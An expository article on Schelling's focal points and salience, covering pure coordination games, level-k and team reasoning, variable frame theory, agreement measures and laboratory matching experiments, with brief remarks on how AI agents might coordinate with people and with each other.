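# Focal points and salience as a basis for AI coordination with strangers

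## The problem of matching a stranger's choice

A focal point is an option that people who cannot communicate choose because it stands out and each expects the other to choose it too. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). He wanted to know how enemies in a limited war could settle on limits they could not negotiate openly, and he began with the easier case of people who want the same thing and only need to act alike. In one example, a man loses his wife in a department store, and they have never agreed where to meet if they are separated. Schelling (1980) thought they had a good chance of finding each other, because each would look for a place so obvious that the other would be sure to think of it too.

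To see how far this ability goes, he put a set of puzzles to what he called an "unscientific sample". In the first, two partners each name heads or tails and win a prize if they name the same side. Thirty-six people said heads and six said tails. In another, the respondent has to meet somebody in New York City. The two have no instructions or earlier understanding about where to go and cannot contact each other, and each knows that the other is in the same position. A related puzzle gives the date of the meeting and asks for the exact minute.

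| Puzzle | Leading answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| One of six printed numbers, starting 7, 100, 13 | 7, slightly ahead of 100 | The first three numbers took 37 of 41 votes |
| One square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Where to meet in New York | Information booth, Grand Central Station | An absolute majority |
| When to meet | Noon | Virtually all |
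| Any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Any amount of money, which each player wins if all name it | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Split $100 into piles A and B | 50–50 | 36 of 41 |
| Vote for the winner of a second ballot, given the first | Robinson, the narrow leader | 20 of 22 |

Schelling also tried a version of the ballot in which Robinson and another candidate, Jones, had tied. He meant to show how hard a tie makes matching, but 16 of 18 respondents chose Jones, apparently because Jones was listed higher.

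The groups were small, and the answers reflect who was in them. In a 2005 interview with Region Focus, the Richmond Federal Reserve's magazine, Schelling recalled that many of his respondents were students at Yale, where he taught in the 1950s, and that a large share of them named the clock at the Grand Central information desk. Respondents in another city might well have named another place. Still, the general finding has held up better than one would expect from such an informal method. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, researchers have widely replicated and extended it, starting with the experiments of Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden in 1994.

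### Why the payoffs do not settle the matter

Apart from the question about money, where a match on a larger sum pays more, these puzzles are all more or less pure coordination games. In a pure coordination game players earn a reward only if they choose the same option, and do not care which one. With three options the payoffs look like this, where the first player picks a row, the second picks a column, and each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

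| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. If both choose A, each gets 1, and a player who switches alone to B or C gets 0, so the pair is an equilibrium. The same is true if both choose B or both choose C. In every other cell both players get 0, and either could gain by switching to the other's option, so none of those cells is an equilibrium. A game of this kind with n options therefore has n equilibria in which both players make a definite choice, one for each option.

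Game theorists rank equilibria in several ways, for instance by which gives everyone the highest payoff or which is safest if the partner errs, but here the equilibria tie on every such test. Thinking harder about the partner does not break the tie either. The best choice for the husband in the store depends on where his wife will go, which depends on where she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and nothing in the payoffs ends that chain.

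Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, formalize the problem by calling a strategy neutral if renaming the options doesn't change it. Two interchangeable players who must both be neutral can only pick at random, giving every option an equal chance. With n options, a player who does this matches with probability 1/n whatever the partner does. No other strategy guarantees more, because the partner may also be picking at random, and then every choice matches with probability 1/n. This probability is 1/2 for heads or tails and 1/16 for Schelling's grid. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, use the example of two agents who each name a number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

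Ballestero and colleagues point out that if labels do not matter, heads or tails is equivalent to a game that rewards the two players for naming different sides, because swapping the names on one player's coin turns the first game into the second. Yet people find matching much easier. They can match by both saying heads, while two players in the same position have no comparable way to make sure that they differ.

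People can therefore match more often than the 1/n expected by chance only by using the labels, meaning an option's name, position or appearance, which don't affect its payoff. Labels help only if both players see the same ones and know that they do. For example, the rule "take the first on the list" doesn't help two people whose lists are in different orders.

### Salience, and what turns it into a focal point

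Salience is the degree to which an option stands out to someone. An option can be highly salient and still be a poor place to meet. Schelling's example is a map on which houses stand out most. If there are three equally prominent houses, two people who each pick one have only a one-in-three chance of meeting, and a player who notices this will look for something else. Schelling tested the idea with a map that had one house and many crossroads. Eleven people chose the house and so met, while the four who chose crossroads all picked different ones.

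Mehta, Starmer and Sugden distinguished three kinds of salience, which the couple in the department store can illustrate. An option has primary salience if it comes to a person's own mind first, whether or not there is anyone to match. The husband likes tools, so he drifts to the tool counter. A person uses secondary salience when they choose what they expect to come to the other's mind first. He supposes that his wife would drift to the bookshelves, so he goes there. A person uses Schelling salience when they choose by a rule that would make both match if both used it. He decides that each of them should go to a place the store has only one of, so he walks to the lost-and-found.

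Secondary salience can fail if both members of a couple use it, because he then waits among the books while she waits by the tools. Strangers probably face less of this risk, since each can only guess at what comes to most people's minds, and those guesses are likely to be similar. A rule that sends both players to the same place avoids the problem, provided that both think of the same rule and that it singles out one option. Schelling notes, for example, that choosing the lost-and-found doesn't help if the store has several.

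Ballestero and colleagues illustrate Schelling salience with the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris, and they note that this kind of salience need not depend on beliefs about what comes to anyone's mind first. The number 1 in Schelling's puzzle looks like a similar case. Schelling attributed its large share of the answers to logic, presumably because the positive whole numbers have a first member and no last. There are two main competing accounts of how people arrive at such answers: level-k reasoning, in which a player chooses the best response to a partner thought to reason one step less deeply, and team reasoning, in which a player asks which rule would be best for "us" if both followed it, and then follows that rule.

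### Strangers and conventions

Two players are strangers when they have no history together, cannot talk before they choose and have not agreed on a rule. The person to meet in New York is a stranger by this definition. The husband and wife fall in between, because they have not agreed what to do if they get separated but know a great deal about each other.

Shared history can make an option obvious to friends but not to strangers. Schelling told Region Focus that the meeting question came from a road trip he took across the United States with two companions. Before leaving, they had each given their mothers a list of cities where they would look for mail, and mail for travellers went to the main post office. When they considered where they would find each other if they got separated in a city, all three thought of the main post office. A stranger who had not been collecting mail would have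 had little reason to think of it.

Even strangers know something about each other. Each knows that the other faces the same puzzle and wants to match, and each usually also assumes a common language or familiarity with the same city, for example. Schelling wrote that prominence "depends on time and place and who the people are". Ordinary people lost on a circular plain may naturally walk to its centre. If the area has an irregular shape, only someone versed in mathematics would expect to meet a partner at its centre of gravity, and going there would make sense only if they believed their partner was versed in mathematics too.

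A convention, by contrast, is a regular way of acting that members of a group follow because they expect each other to. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* sets out the philosopher David Lewis's account of how conventions last. Each member expects the others to follow the convention and so has a reason to follow it too. Doing so confirms the others' expectations. The paper's example is driving in an unfamiliar country, where a newcomer may find it surprisingly hard to work out whether a convention is in force and, if so, what it is.

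In practice, a convention serves people who have lived with it or learned about it, while a focal point can work the first time two people meet. A convention can be arbitrary, with nothing about it that an outsider would pick out. Each can give rise to the other. Two people who met at the information booth last time have a precedent, and after enough meetings they have a convention. An old convention can also give strangers a focal point, as long as both come from places that have it. Schelling thought that heads beats tails because of "some kind of conventional priority", similar to the one that puts A before B and C, but weaker.

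### Measuring agreement

Researchers need a way to say how well a group of people would match if they played each other. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the chance that two randomly drawn players give the same answer. Many papers call it the coordination index. If N people have answered and c_j of them chose option j, then, summing over all the options,

```
agreement rate = Σ (c_j / N) × ((c_j − 1) / (N − 1))
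```

The first factor is the chance that the first person drawn chose option j, and the second is the chance that another person, drawn from those who remain, also chose it. For Schelling's 36 heads and 6 tails, this gives (36/42 × 35/41) + (6/42 × 5/41) ≈ 0.73 + 0.02, or about 0.75.

An agreement rate of 0.75 is less impressive with two options than with twenty. The normalised coordination index corrects for this by multiplying the agreement rate by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores the number of options. Heads or tails scores 2 × 0.75, or 1.5. In the grid puzzle, 24 of 41 people chose the upper left corner, and all but three of the others chose squares on the same diagonal, so the agreement rate is between 0.37 and 0.45. That is well below the rate for the coin, but the grid has sixteen squares, so its normalised index is about 6 or 7. Puzzles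 such as "write some positive number" have no fixed list of options, so only the plain agreement rate is available for them.

When the two players come from different groups, the relevant quantity is cross-agreement, the agreement rate between a member of one group and a member of the other. If a share p_j of the first group and a share q_j of the second choose option j, then

```
cross-agreement = Σ p_j × q_j
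```

A computer program that always answers heads when playing heads or tails with Schelling's respondents would match them 86 per cent of the time. This is more often than they match each other, because some of them choose tails. A program that always answers tails would match them 14 per cent of the time, less often than if it flipped a coin, even though two copies of it would always match each other.

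### Two questions about AI agents

Aharon and colleagues describe a search for a missing person in which a human commander works with autonomous drones and planning software built on large language models. Time is short and information is patchy, so they may all have to choose the same place, such as where somebody last saw the missing person, with little or no discussion. If AI agents don't find the same things salient as people do, coordination between them may fail whenever there is little chance to communicate, however capable the agents are otherwise.

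The other question is whether AI agents find the same things salient. Ballestero and colleagues give reasons to expect that they often will: many language models have learned from similar text and share much of their design, and some agents run on the same model. But agents from different developers, or with different instructions and views of a task, may each favour a different option among many equally good ones.

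## Theories of how people reach the same answer

An agent that has to match a stranger's choice could work out which option people tend to like best, or it could look for a rule that would lead both players to the same option regardless of their preferences. The two methods often give the same answer. Economists and philosophers disagree about which one people use and whether either is rational.

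### Guessing the likeliest favourite

Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, trace the first account to Lewis, who thought that people with no reason to prefer one action to another tend to take whatever stands out, as a shopper faced with dozens of similar toothpastes might take the one in the brightest packaging. Although the shopper isn't coordinating with anyone, a person who knows that shoppers do this can predict their choices, and a person who knows that others make such predictions can predict those people too.

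Level-k theory models this in steps. A level-0 player follows primary salience and chooses their own favourite. A level-1 player assumes that the partner is at level 0, so they follow secondary salience and choose the option the partner is most likely to favour. A level-2 player assumes that the partner is at level 1, and so on.

Suppose that two people have to name the same ice cream from a list of five, and that favourites in the population divide up like this (the figures are invented):

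| Flavour | Share of people whose favourite it is |
|---|---|
| Chocolate | 30% |
| Vanilla | 25% |
| Strawberry | 25% |
| Mint | 20% |
| Garlic | 0% |

Two level-0 players match only if they share a favourite, which has a probability of 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.20², or about 0.26. That is hardly better than the 0.20 they would get by choosing at random. A level-1 player says chocolate, which matches a level-0 partner 30 per cent of the time. Level-2 players also say chocolate because level-1 players do, as do players at every higher level, so two players at level 1 or above always match. If half the population is at level 0 and half is higher up, chocolate gets 65 per cent of the answers and the agreement rate is about 0.46.

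In cognitive hierarchy theory, each player instead responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, not just the one immediately below. This makes no difference here, because chocolate is the most common answer at every level.

A five-point lead in taste has become near-unanimity only because the level-1 players knew which flavour was the most common favourite. If 60 per cent of them think it is chocolate and 40 per cent think it is vanilla, they match each other 52 per cent of the time. Garlic can't win however many levels there are, because each level builds on the one below and nobody at the lowest level chooses it.

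The theory's predictions depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about level 0. According to *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017), the usual assumption is that level-0 players choose at random, with equal chances for every option. Modellers often suppose that these players exist only in the minds of level-1 players. Assuming random choice works well enough if the options pay different amounts. With prizes of 10, 9 and 8 for matching, a level-1 player expects 3.33, 3 and 2.67 from the three options and chooses the first. In the ice cream game, though, every flavour would give a level-1 player the same one-in-five chance of matching, so the theory would predict nothing. To explain focal points, it needs either level-0 players who favour some options or some way of grouping the options.

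### Asking which rule would work for both

Team reasoning, which Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach did most to develop, starts by comparing rules that both players could follow, rather than by predicting what the partner will do. In the ice cream game, a team reasoner might compare three rules. "Name your own favourite" produces a match about 26 per cent of the time. "Name the most popular flavour" would always work if everyone agreed on which flavour that is, but with the 60–40 split it works 52 per cent of the time. "Name the one that doesn't belong" leads to garlic. If 95 per cent of people would read the rule that way, two players who follow it match at least 90 per cent of the time. So a team reasoner says garlic, although nobody prefers it or expects anyone else to.

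The theory can also favour an option that is worth less. Faillo and colleagues describe a game with two options worth 10 to each player and a third worth 9 to each. The two tens differ only in position. If both players choose a ten, they match half the time and get 5 each on average. If both choose the nine, they always get 9 each, so the nine is best for the team.

A label on one of the tens could reverse this, but only if nearly all players judged the same ten more prominent. Suppose each player independently has probability q of judging a particular ten more prominent. They then match with probability q² + (1 − q)². Their average winnings are ten times that, which reaches 9 only when q is about 0.95. At q = 0.8, they win only 6.8 on average.

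When two options pay the same, a team has no odd one out to choose. Bardsley and Ule conclude that neither team reasoning nor a best reply to random choice can explain how people play such games, which leaves psychological salience as the most likely reason people say heads rather than tails.

### Choosing among the features one notices

Choosing "the one that doesn't belong" only helps players who see why it doesn't belong. Bacharach's variable frame theory deals with this limit. In *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) say that people play the game rationally, but their perceptions and other nonrational characteristics determine which game they are playing. A player's frame is the set of features the player thinks about. Options that look the same within the frame are interchangeable, so a player who wants one of them can only pick at random.

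*The Doors of Perception* (Charness and Sontuoso, 2019) uses the example of two players trying to pick the same object from a cyan triangle, a cyan diamond and a lavender triangle. For a player who notices only colour, three plans could form an equilibrium. The players match with probability 1/3 if both pick any object at random, 1/2 if both pick a cyan object at random, and 1 if both pick the lavender triangle, so this player picks the lavender triangle. By the same reasoning, a player who notices only shape picks the diamond. Each choice always succeeds with a partner who notices the same attribute, but these two players will never match each other.

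The case is harder when some people notice a feature and others miss it. Suppose two players try to pick the same block from a set of three red and seven blue, and one of the blue blocks has a faint mark. Each player notices the mark with probability v, independently of the other. A player who misses it picks a red block, because the chance of a match is 1/3 if both players pick red at random, compared with 1/7 if both pick blue.

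A player who sees the mark knows that her partner may have missed it. If everyone who sees the mark chooses it, her chance of a match is v. If they all ignore it and pick a red block, her chance is 1/3. So if all who see the mark reason alike, they do better by choosing it when v exceeds 1/3.

| Chance v of noticing the mark | Her chance if all who see it go to it | Her chance if the others go to it and she picks red | Her chance if everyone picks red | Average over all players if those who see it go to it |
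|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The threshold for using the mark depends on whether players decide before or after noticing it. A player who has noticed the mark and expects others who notice it to choose it does better by choosing it too once v, the probability that a player notices the mark, exceeds 1/4. Her only alternative is to pick a red block and hope that her partner missed the mark and picked the same block, which has probability (1 − v)/3. At v = 0.3 she should choose the mark if the others do, even though they would all do better if they all ignored it. Two people who could agree on a rule before either knew whether they would notice the mark should use it only if v exceeds 1/2. Below that, the players who miss the mark lose more than the players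 who see it gain.

Charness and Sontuoso object that Bacharach's equilibrium isn't stable, because players can discover features they had overlooked and then want to choose differently. In their version, a player responds only to the kinds of partner she can imagine. For example, a player who has never thought about shape can't imagine a partner who chooses by shape. She reconsiders when she notices something new.

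Charness and Sontuoso tested this with pairs of people who saw the same three blocks and earned $1.25 each if they chose the same one. In the baseline version, players described the blocks in their own words, estimated what others would choose, and then chose. They mostly chose the odd colour, and less often the odd shape. A second group also answered three questions about how likely the other participants were to have noticed the order, colours and shapes of the blocks. The questions didn't reveal what anybody had chosen, but this group picked the odd colour significantly less often. The researchers think the questions made some players realise that their reason for choosing it was weaker than they had thought. When the researchers instead labelled the blocks for everyone by a single feature, such as shape, players matched more often.

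That is good evidence that what people notice affects what they choose. It doesn't show how they reason from what they notice, because level-k players and team reasoners could both use the same frame.

### Options that no relabelling can swap

Players can use symmetry to find candidate focal points without knowing anyone's tastes. Aharon and colleagues sort the possible meeting points into groups called orbits. Two options are in the same orbit if a relabelling that leaves the puzzle unchanged can turn one into the other. Both players then find the members of an orbit equally salient, so if they both choose from the same orbit of m members, they match with probability 1/m. An option that no such relabelling can swap with another is alone in its orbit, so two players who choose that orbit always meet.

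If players may see a three-by-three grid rotated or reflected, the four corners can change places with each other, and so can the four squares in the middle of the sides, but the centre stays where it is. Schelling's four-by-four grid has no such square. Its sets of interchangeable squares, or orbits, are the four corners, the four inner squares and the remaining eight on the edges, so players who rely on symmetry alone can match at most a quarter of the time. Schelling's respondents did better, probably because they read the grid from the top left. But reading it that way distinguishes all sixteen squares, so each is alone in its orbit and symmetry no longer favours any of them.

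Aharon and colleagues describe two situations in which players with different salience rankings still have a unique focal point. Either only one orbit has a single member, or several do but both players rank the same one first. Without one of these conditions, there may be no focal point. If one player finds A far more salient than B and the other finds B far more salient than A, each picks the option they find more salient and they fail to coordinate. Even players with identical rankings have no unique focal point if options tie for first place, as with Schelling's equally prominent houses. A small random disturbance to the salience scores would break the tie, but both players would have to receive the same disturbance, which amounts to giving them a shared signal.

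The players also have to agree on what counts as interchangeable. In the earlier example of the cyan triangle, cyan diamond and lavender triangle, some players might notice both colour and shape and give them equal weight. For them, exchanging the roles of colour and shape swaps the diamond with the lavender triangle and leaves the cyan triangle in place. By the symmetry argument, they should choose the cyan triangle, even though it is the only object with neither a unique colour nor a unique shape. For players who put colour first, as most of Charness and Sontuoso's seem to have done, the exchange isn't a symmetry, and the lavender triangle is the one to choose. Other-Play, a method for training AI agents, relies on the same idea and requires its designers to specify the symmetries.

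### Whether best-response reasoning can justify the focal choice

A player's best response is the choice that gives the best result, given what they expect their partner to do. The main dispute is whether a player who looks only for best responses has any reason to make the focal choice if they don't already expect their partner to make it.

Colombo and Guala (2021), in *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*, illustrate the problem with a couple, Ann and Bob, who are leaving work and can't phone each other. One of them has to collect the children and the other has to buy dinner. Ann's office is near the superstore and Bob's is near the nursery, so obviously Ann should buy dinner and Bob should collect the children. If they swap jobs, they waste time but get both done, while if they choose the same job, the other is left undone. But swapping is also an equilibrium, because if each expects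 the other to take the less convenient job, each should take the less convenient job too. So Ann and Bob face the same endless chain of expectations as the couple in the department store, even though one arrangement is clearly better.

Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game, because one way of coordinating is better for everyone than the other. Variable frame theory turns a game with labels into a Hi-Lo game. Someone who notices only the colours of the ten blocks chooses between a plan that works a third of the time and one that works a seventh of the time. Both are equilibria, since a player who expects the partner to pick a blue block should pick a blue one too. Bacharach and Bernasconi's claim that it is rational to play focal points therefore depends on whether it is rational to choose the better equilibrium in a Hi-Lo game.

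Level-k theorists avoid this circularity by assuming that the lowest-level player doesn't reason about the partner at all. The economist Herbert Gintis proposed a related argument: a player who has no idea what the partner will do should treat each of the partner's options as equally likely. If the prizes for matching are 10 and 9, the first option is then worth 5 on average and the second 4.5. Bardsley and Ule consider the logic dubious, though defensible for people with limited reasoning ability. It assumes that the partner chooses at random, but a partner who reasoned the same way would choose the first option. Colombo and Guala accept that such theories can explain why people succeed, but not that they show the choice is rational.

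This criticism is weaker when a player has evidence about other people. Someone who knows that chocolate is the most popular flavour, and that many people simply name their favourite, has an ordinary reason to say chocolate. But best-response reasoning can't give two perfectly rational players a starting point when each knows only that the other is rational.

People who reason as a team can begin to coordinate by comparing whole arrangements rather than single actions. The standard objection is that deciding whether to reason this way is itself a coordination problem, because the benefit depends on the partner doing the same. Bacharach answered that nobody decides to join the team. How the situation looks psychologically triggers the switch from "I" to "we", and a player only needs to be confident that it looks that way to the partner as well. Sugden points instead to existing practices.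 People have seen others reason as a team before, so they expect it again. In his view, a practice need not be the best one available as long as it benefits everyone.

Colombo and Guala note that both answers put the crucial step outside rationality, and they try to bring it back in with what they call belief-less reasoning. Ann reasons that she and Bob each want the best outcome for themselves, and that the best way for both to get it is for her to go to the superstore and him to go to the nursery. She concludes that they will do so, which makes her expectation about Bob a result of her reasoning rather than a premise. Colombo and Guala argue that it is rational to ignore the partner's beliefs here because thinking about them doesn't settle what to do, whereas thinking about what both players want does.

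Ann's confidence in the last step is still open to question, since Bob will go to the nursery only if he reasons as she does or reaches the same conclusion another way. The argument is at least plausible when one outcome is visibly best for both, but it helps less with labels. Garlic is the best answer only if the partner also sees it as the odd one out, and whether to go to the marked block depends on v, which is a belief about the partner. So players still need beliefs about what the other has noticed, even if they can perhaps do without beliefs about each other's choices.

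### Telling the theories apart

A focal choice often fits more than one theory. Bardsley and Ule give the example of matching on one of four cars: Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. The most common answer is Ford. A team reasoner could choose Ford by dividing the list into one ordinary brand and three luxury ones, and seeing that aiming for a luxury brand would match only a third of the time. But a level-1 player could make the same division and think the partner equally likely to want "the ordinary one" or "a luxury one". Ford would then match half the time and any particular luxury car a sixth of the time.

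The game with two tens and a nine has the same ambiguity. Faillo and colleagues predict that a team reasoner will choose the nine and a level-1 player will choose a ten. The level-1 player assumes the partner picks among the three at random, which gives a ten an expected payoff of 3.33 and the nine 3. But if the level-1 player instead thinks the partner is equally likely to choose "a ten" or "the nine", the expected payoffs are 2.5 for a ten and 4.5 for the nine, so the level-1 player would also choose the nine.

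One way to test the version of level-k theory in which level-0 players choose their favourite is to ask some people for their favourite, others to guess what a partner would pick, and others to try to match a partner. It would be evidence against the theory if the people trying to match converged on something that few people like and few expect others to like. Bardsley and co-authors ran an experiment of this kind in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

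Another approach is to change the payoffs so that the best response to random choice is far from the best plan for the team. Bardsley and Ule did this with a game that Gintis had suggested. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount. Otherwise, both lose the larger number. The best plan for the team is for both to choose 10. Against a partner who chooses at random, 10 is the worst choice, with an average loss of 8, while 2 and 3 are the best, with an average loss of 5.2. The results were inconsistent with players responding to random choice. Team reasoning described the most common behaviour, although Gintis had suggested it would fail in this game, and some of the variation fitted neither theory. In a version with harder calculations, a little of the behaviour looked like a response to random choice.

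Experimenters can test variable frame theory by varying what players notice, as Charness and Sontuoso did. They could also make the mark on the blue block gradually clearer and see when people who notice it begin to choose it. A switch near v = 1/3 would suggest that these people are asking what everyone who sees the mark should do, while a switch only near 1/2 would suggest that they are also considering players who miss it.

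Faillo and colleagues doubt that any one theory will explain every case. In their experiment, team reasoning and level-k theory made opposite predictions in nine of eighteen three-option games, and neither theory succeeded throughout. Players were more likely to behave like team reasoners when the team's best option paid them more equally than the alternatives did, and less likely when each alternative would have paid both players more. In Gintis's game, the team's best option also has the biggest prize, whereas choosing the nine or garlic requires people to see the merit of an unattractive option. Bardsley and Ule's result may therefore be weak evidence of whether people would find those answers.

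## Laboratory experiments in which players' interests coincide

If two people who are asked to name the same flower both write "rose", they may have reasoned their way to a common answer, or each may have written the first flower that came to mind. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated these possibilities by putting the same questions to two groups. People in the picking group could answer however they wished. Each person in the matching group tried to give the same answer as a randomly chosen partner in the room, whose identity they never learned. As long as the two groups contain similar people, any difference between their answers comes from the wish to match. Researchers used the design again in 2025 with a US sample.

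Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces the leading answers to four of the questions. The percentages fit groups of 88 pickers and 90 matchers.

| Question | Picking group | Matching group |
|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6%, daisy 10.2%, tulip 9.1% | Rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3%, daffodil 6.7% |
| Any year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 6.8%, 2000 6.8%, 1968 5.7% | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1%, 1969 5.6% |
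| Any colour | Blue 38.6%, red 33.0%, green 12.5% | Red 58.9%, blue 27.8% |
| Any positive number | 7 11.4%, 2 10.2%, 10 5.7%, 1 4.5% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4%, 10 13.3%, 2 11.1% |

People picking a flower already favour "rose", and trying to match strengthens that preference. Two people who were just picking would both write "rose" about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent for two people trying to match.

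Shared habit can't explain the numbers in the same way. If people habitually wrote 1, the pickers would have written it too, but only about four of them did, compared with 36 of the matchers. Someone guessing a picker's number would be right 4.5 per cent of the time with 1 and 11.4 per cent of the time with 7. Someone guessing a matcher's number would be right 40 per cent of the time with 1 and only 14.4 per cent of the time with 7. So 1 is a good answer only because other people who are trying to match also choose it. Geurts suggests that players may not notice the feature they use until they need something to share.

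The year question shows a similar jump. The matchers settled on 1990, probably the current year. The pickers gave many different years, and some may have written their birth year.

The switch from blue to red is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about five people separated the two colours in the picking group, so a matcher could easily have believed that red was more popular and chosen it for that reason. A defender of level-k theory could similarly argue that matchers chose 1 because they wrongly believed most people write it. The experiment rules out the idea that matchers give the first answer that comes to mind (primary salience). But nobody asked the participants what they thought a picker would say, so the experiment doesn't distinguish secondary salience, where people predict each other's first thoughts, from Schelling salience, where they look for a rule that would work for both.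 Janssen (1997) draws the same limited conclusion in *Focal Points*, a survey of the early research.

Janssen gives agreement rates of 0.80 for naming a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. The year percentages in the table imply a rate of about 0.39, so his figure presumably comes from a different group of people. He also points out that agreement was never complete, and that a theory of focal points should therefore explain the failures as well as the successes.

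### Predicting the focal point in advance

Calling an answer salient after most people have chosen it explains very little. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden raised this worry themselves in a companion paper, also from 1994, warning that talk of salience could be "nothing more than an ex post rationalization". They therefore stated some rules beforehand and tested them on ten assignment games. In each game, both players see the same arrangement of circles and squares, and each assigns every circle to a square. They win if their assignments are identical. The rules were to assign each circle to the nearest square, keep grouped circles together, and give each square the same number of circles.

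According to Janssen, the rules predicted an assignment in eight of the games, and it was the most common one in seven of them. This is a much better test of the rules than explaining the answers afterwards. But players coordinated almost as well in the two games for which the rules made no prediction. They must have used other rules there, and may have used them in some of the eight games too.

### Adding a guessing task

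The experiment that Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) describe in *Explaining Focal Points* had three tasks. In the pick task, people chose any option from a short list. In the guess task, they tried to name the option that a picker had chosen, and in the coordinate task they tried to match a partner who was trying to match them. The researchers ran the experiment in Amsterdam and in Nottingham, with about 50 people at each site and 14 questions each. (Other researchers have since put these questions to language models.) These are the mean normalised coordination indices, on which random choice scores about 1:

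| Task | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Guess | 1.27 | 1.98 |
| Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.18 |

For a list of four options, the Amsterdam scores would correspond to agreement rates of 0.28, 0.32 and 0.46, and the Nottingham scores to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.55.

Pickers at both sites agreed little more often than they would have by choosing at random, so shared taste accounts for almost none of the success in the coordinate task. In the guess task, where people only guessed what a picker had chosen, Nottingham participants already showed about four-fifths of the improvement from picking to coordinating, while Amsterdam participants showed about a fifth.

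A level-1 player names the option most likely to be the other player's favourite in both the guess and coordinate tasks, while a team reasoner may look for a shared rule only in the coordinate task. The Nottingham scores are what one would expect if most people coordinated by guessing each other's favourites, while the Amsterdam scores suggest that people were doing something else.

Average rates of agreement alone can't show whether coordinators used team reasoning. If guessers lean slightly towards one option, level-2 players who expect this will choose it much more often, just as a narrow lead for chocolate became near-unanimity in the ice cream example. Coordinators could then agree far more than guessers without any team reasoning. Guessers and coordinators could also agree among themselves to the same degree while favouring different options. Comparing the options that people chose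 in each task is more informative.

Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, give two examples of people choosing the odd one out, citing Bardsley and co-authors together with Bacharach and Bernasconi. People chose Mannheim over Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, and glass over diamond, emerald and sapphire. Mannheim is the only one of the cities that isn't a capital, and it is probably the least likely to be anyone's favourite. A player who expected the partner to name a favourite would presumably have said Berlin or diamond. But the ambiguity about Ford in the list of cars remains, because a level-1 player who divides the second list into "glass" and "a gem" could also say glass.

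Bardsley and co-authors found strong support for team reasoning in Amsterdam and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in Nottingham, although the designs barely differed. They concluded from these results and from questionnaires that how players reason depends on the context of the decision. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues report that people's choices in the coordination games correlated with the favourites they later gave in the questionnaires, which suggests that taste influences people's choices even when they are trying to match.

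The guess scores may help explain the split. Nottingham participants had similar ideas about what a picker would choose, so they could match reasonably well by guessing favourites. Amsterdam participants didn't, and anyone who noticed how hard it was to predict a favourite had a reason to look for a rule instead. This would fit Faillo and colleagues' finding that the same population can reason as a team in some games and not in others. But this interpretation rests on six averages, and one experiment at each site can't show whether the difference came from the students, small details of the procedure or chance.

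### Lists and open questions

Bardsley and co-authors gave people lists to choose from, whereas the flower and number questions let them write anything. A list might make matching easier because it leaves fewer ways to differ. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues tested this in 2009 with 100 students at the University of East Anglia in Norwich. Each student tried to match a partner in 16 categories. In half of them the student could name anything in the category, and in the other half the student had to choose from the five most common answers in a pilot. Each student saw the options in a different random order, so nobody could match by taking the first one.

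| Category | Most common answer without a list | Agreement rate | Most common answer with a list | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Football | 0.85 | Football | 0.65 |
| Fruits | Apple | 0.62 | Apple | 0.41 |
| Cities | London | 0.42 | Norwich | 0.46 |
| Car manufacturers | Ford | 0.42 | Ferrari | 0.33 |
| Colours | Blue | 0.34 | Red | 0.25 |
| Metals | Iron | 0.24 | Gold | 0.57 |
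| Positive numbers | 1 | 0.18 | 10 | 0.27 |
| Average of all 16 | | 0.447 | | 0.409 |

On average, people matched slightly more often without a list. The difference was significant in six categories, but in only two of them at the usual 5 per cent level. For metals, people matched significantly more often with a list. Overall, using lists probably doesn't overstate how well people would coordinate on an open question.

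Giving players a list did change their answers. Students named Ford when they could name any manufacturer, but students from the same population named Ferrari when the list included both. Without a list, the most common colour was blue, whereas the 1994 matching group had chosen red, which is another reason not to conclude much from the earlier switch.

To find out what people were doing, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues asked another 198 students to apply seven rules to the same categories. For example, they asked for the student's favourite, the best-known member, the most typical example and the one least similar to the rest. Each student applied the rules directly to half the categories. For the other half, the student guessed what someone else had answered. The researchers then worked out how often two people would match if both used a given rule. These are the rates for three of the rules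 when both players are guessing at the other's answer:

| Rule | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| Best known | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Favourite | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Odd one out | 0.10 | 0.51 |

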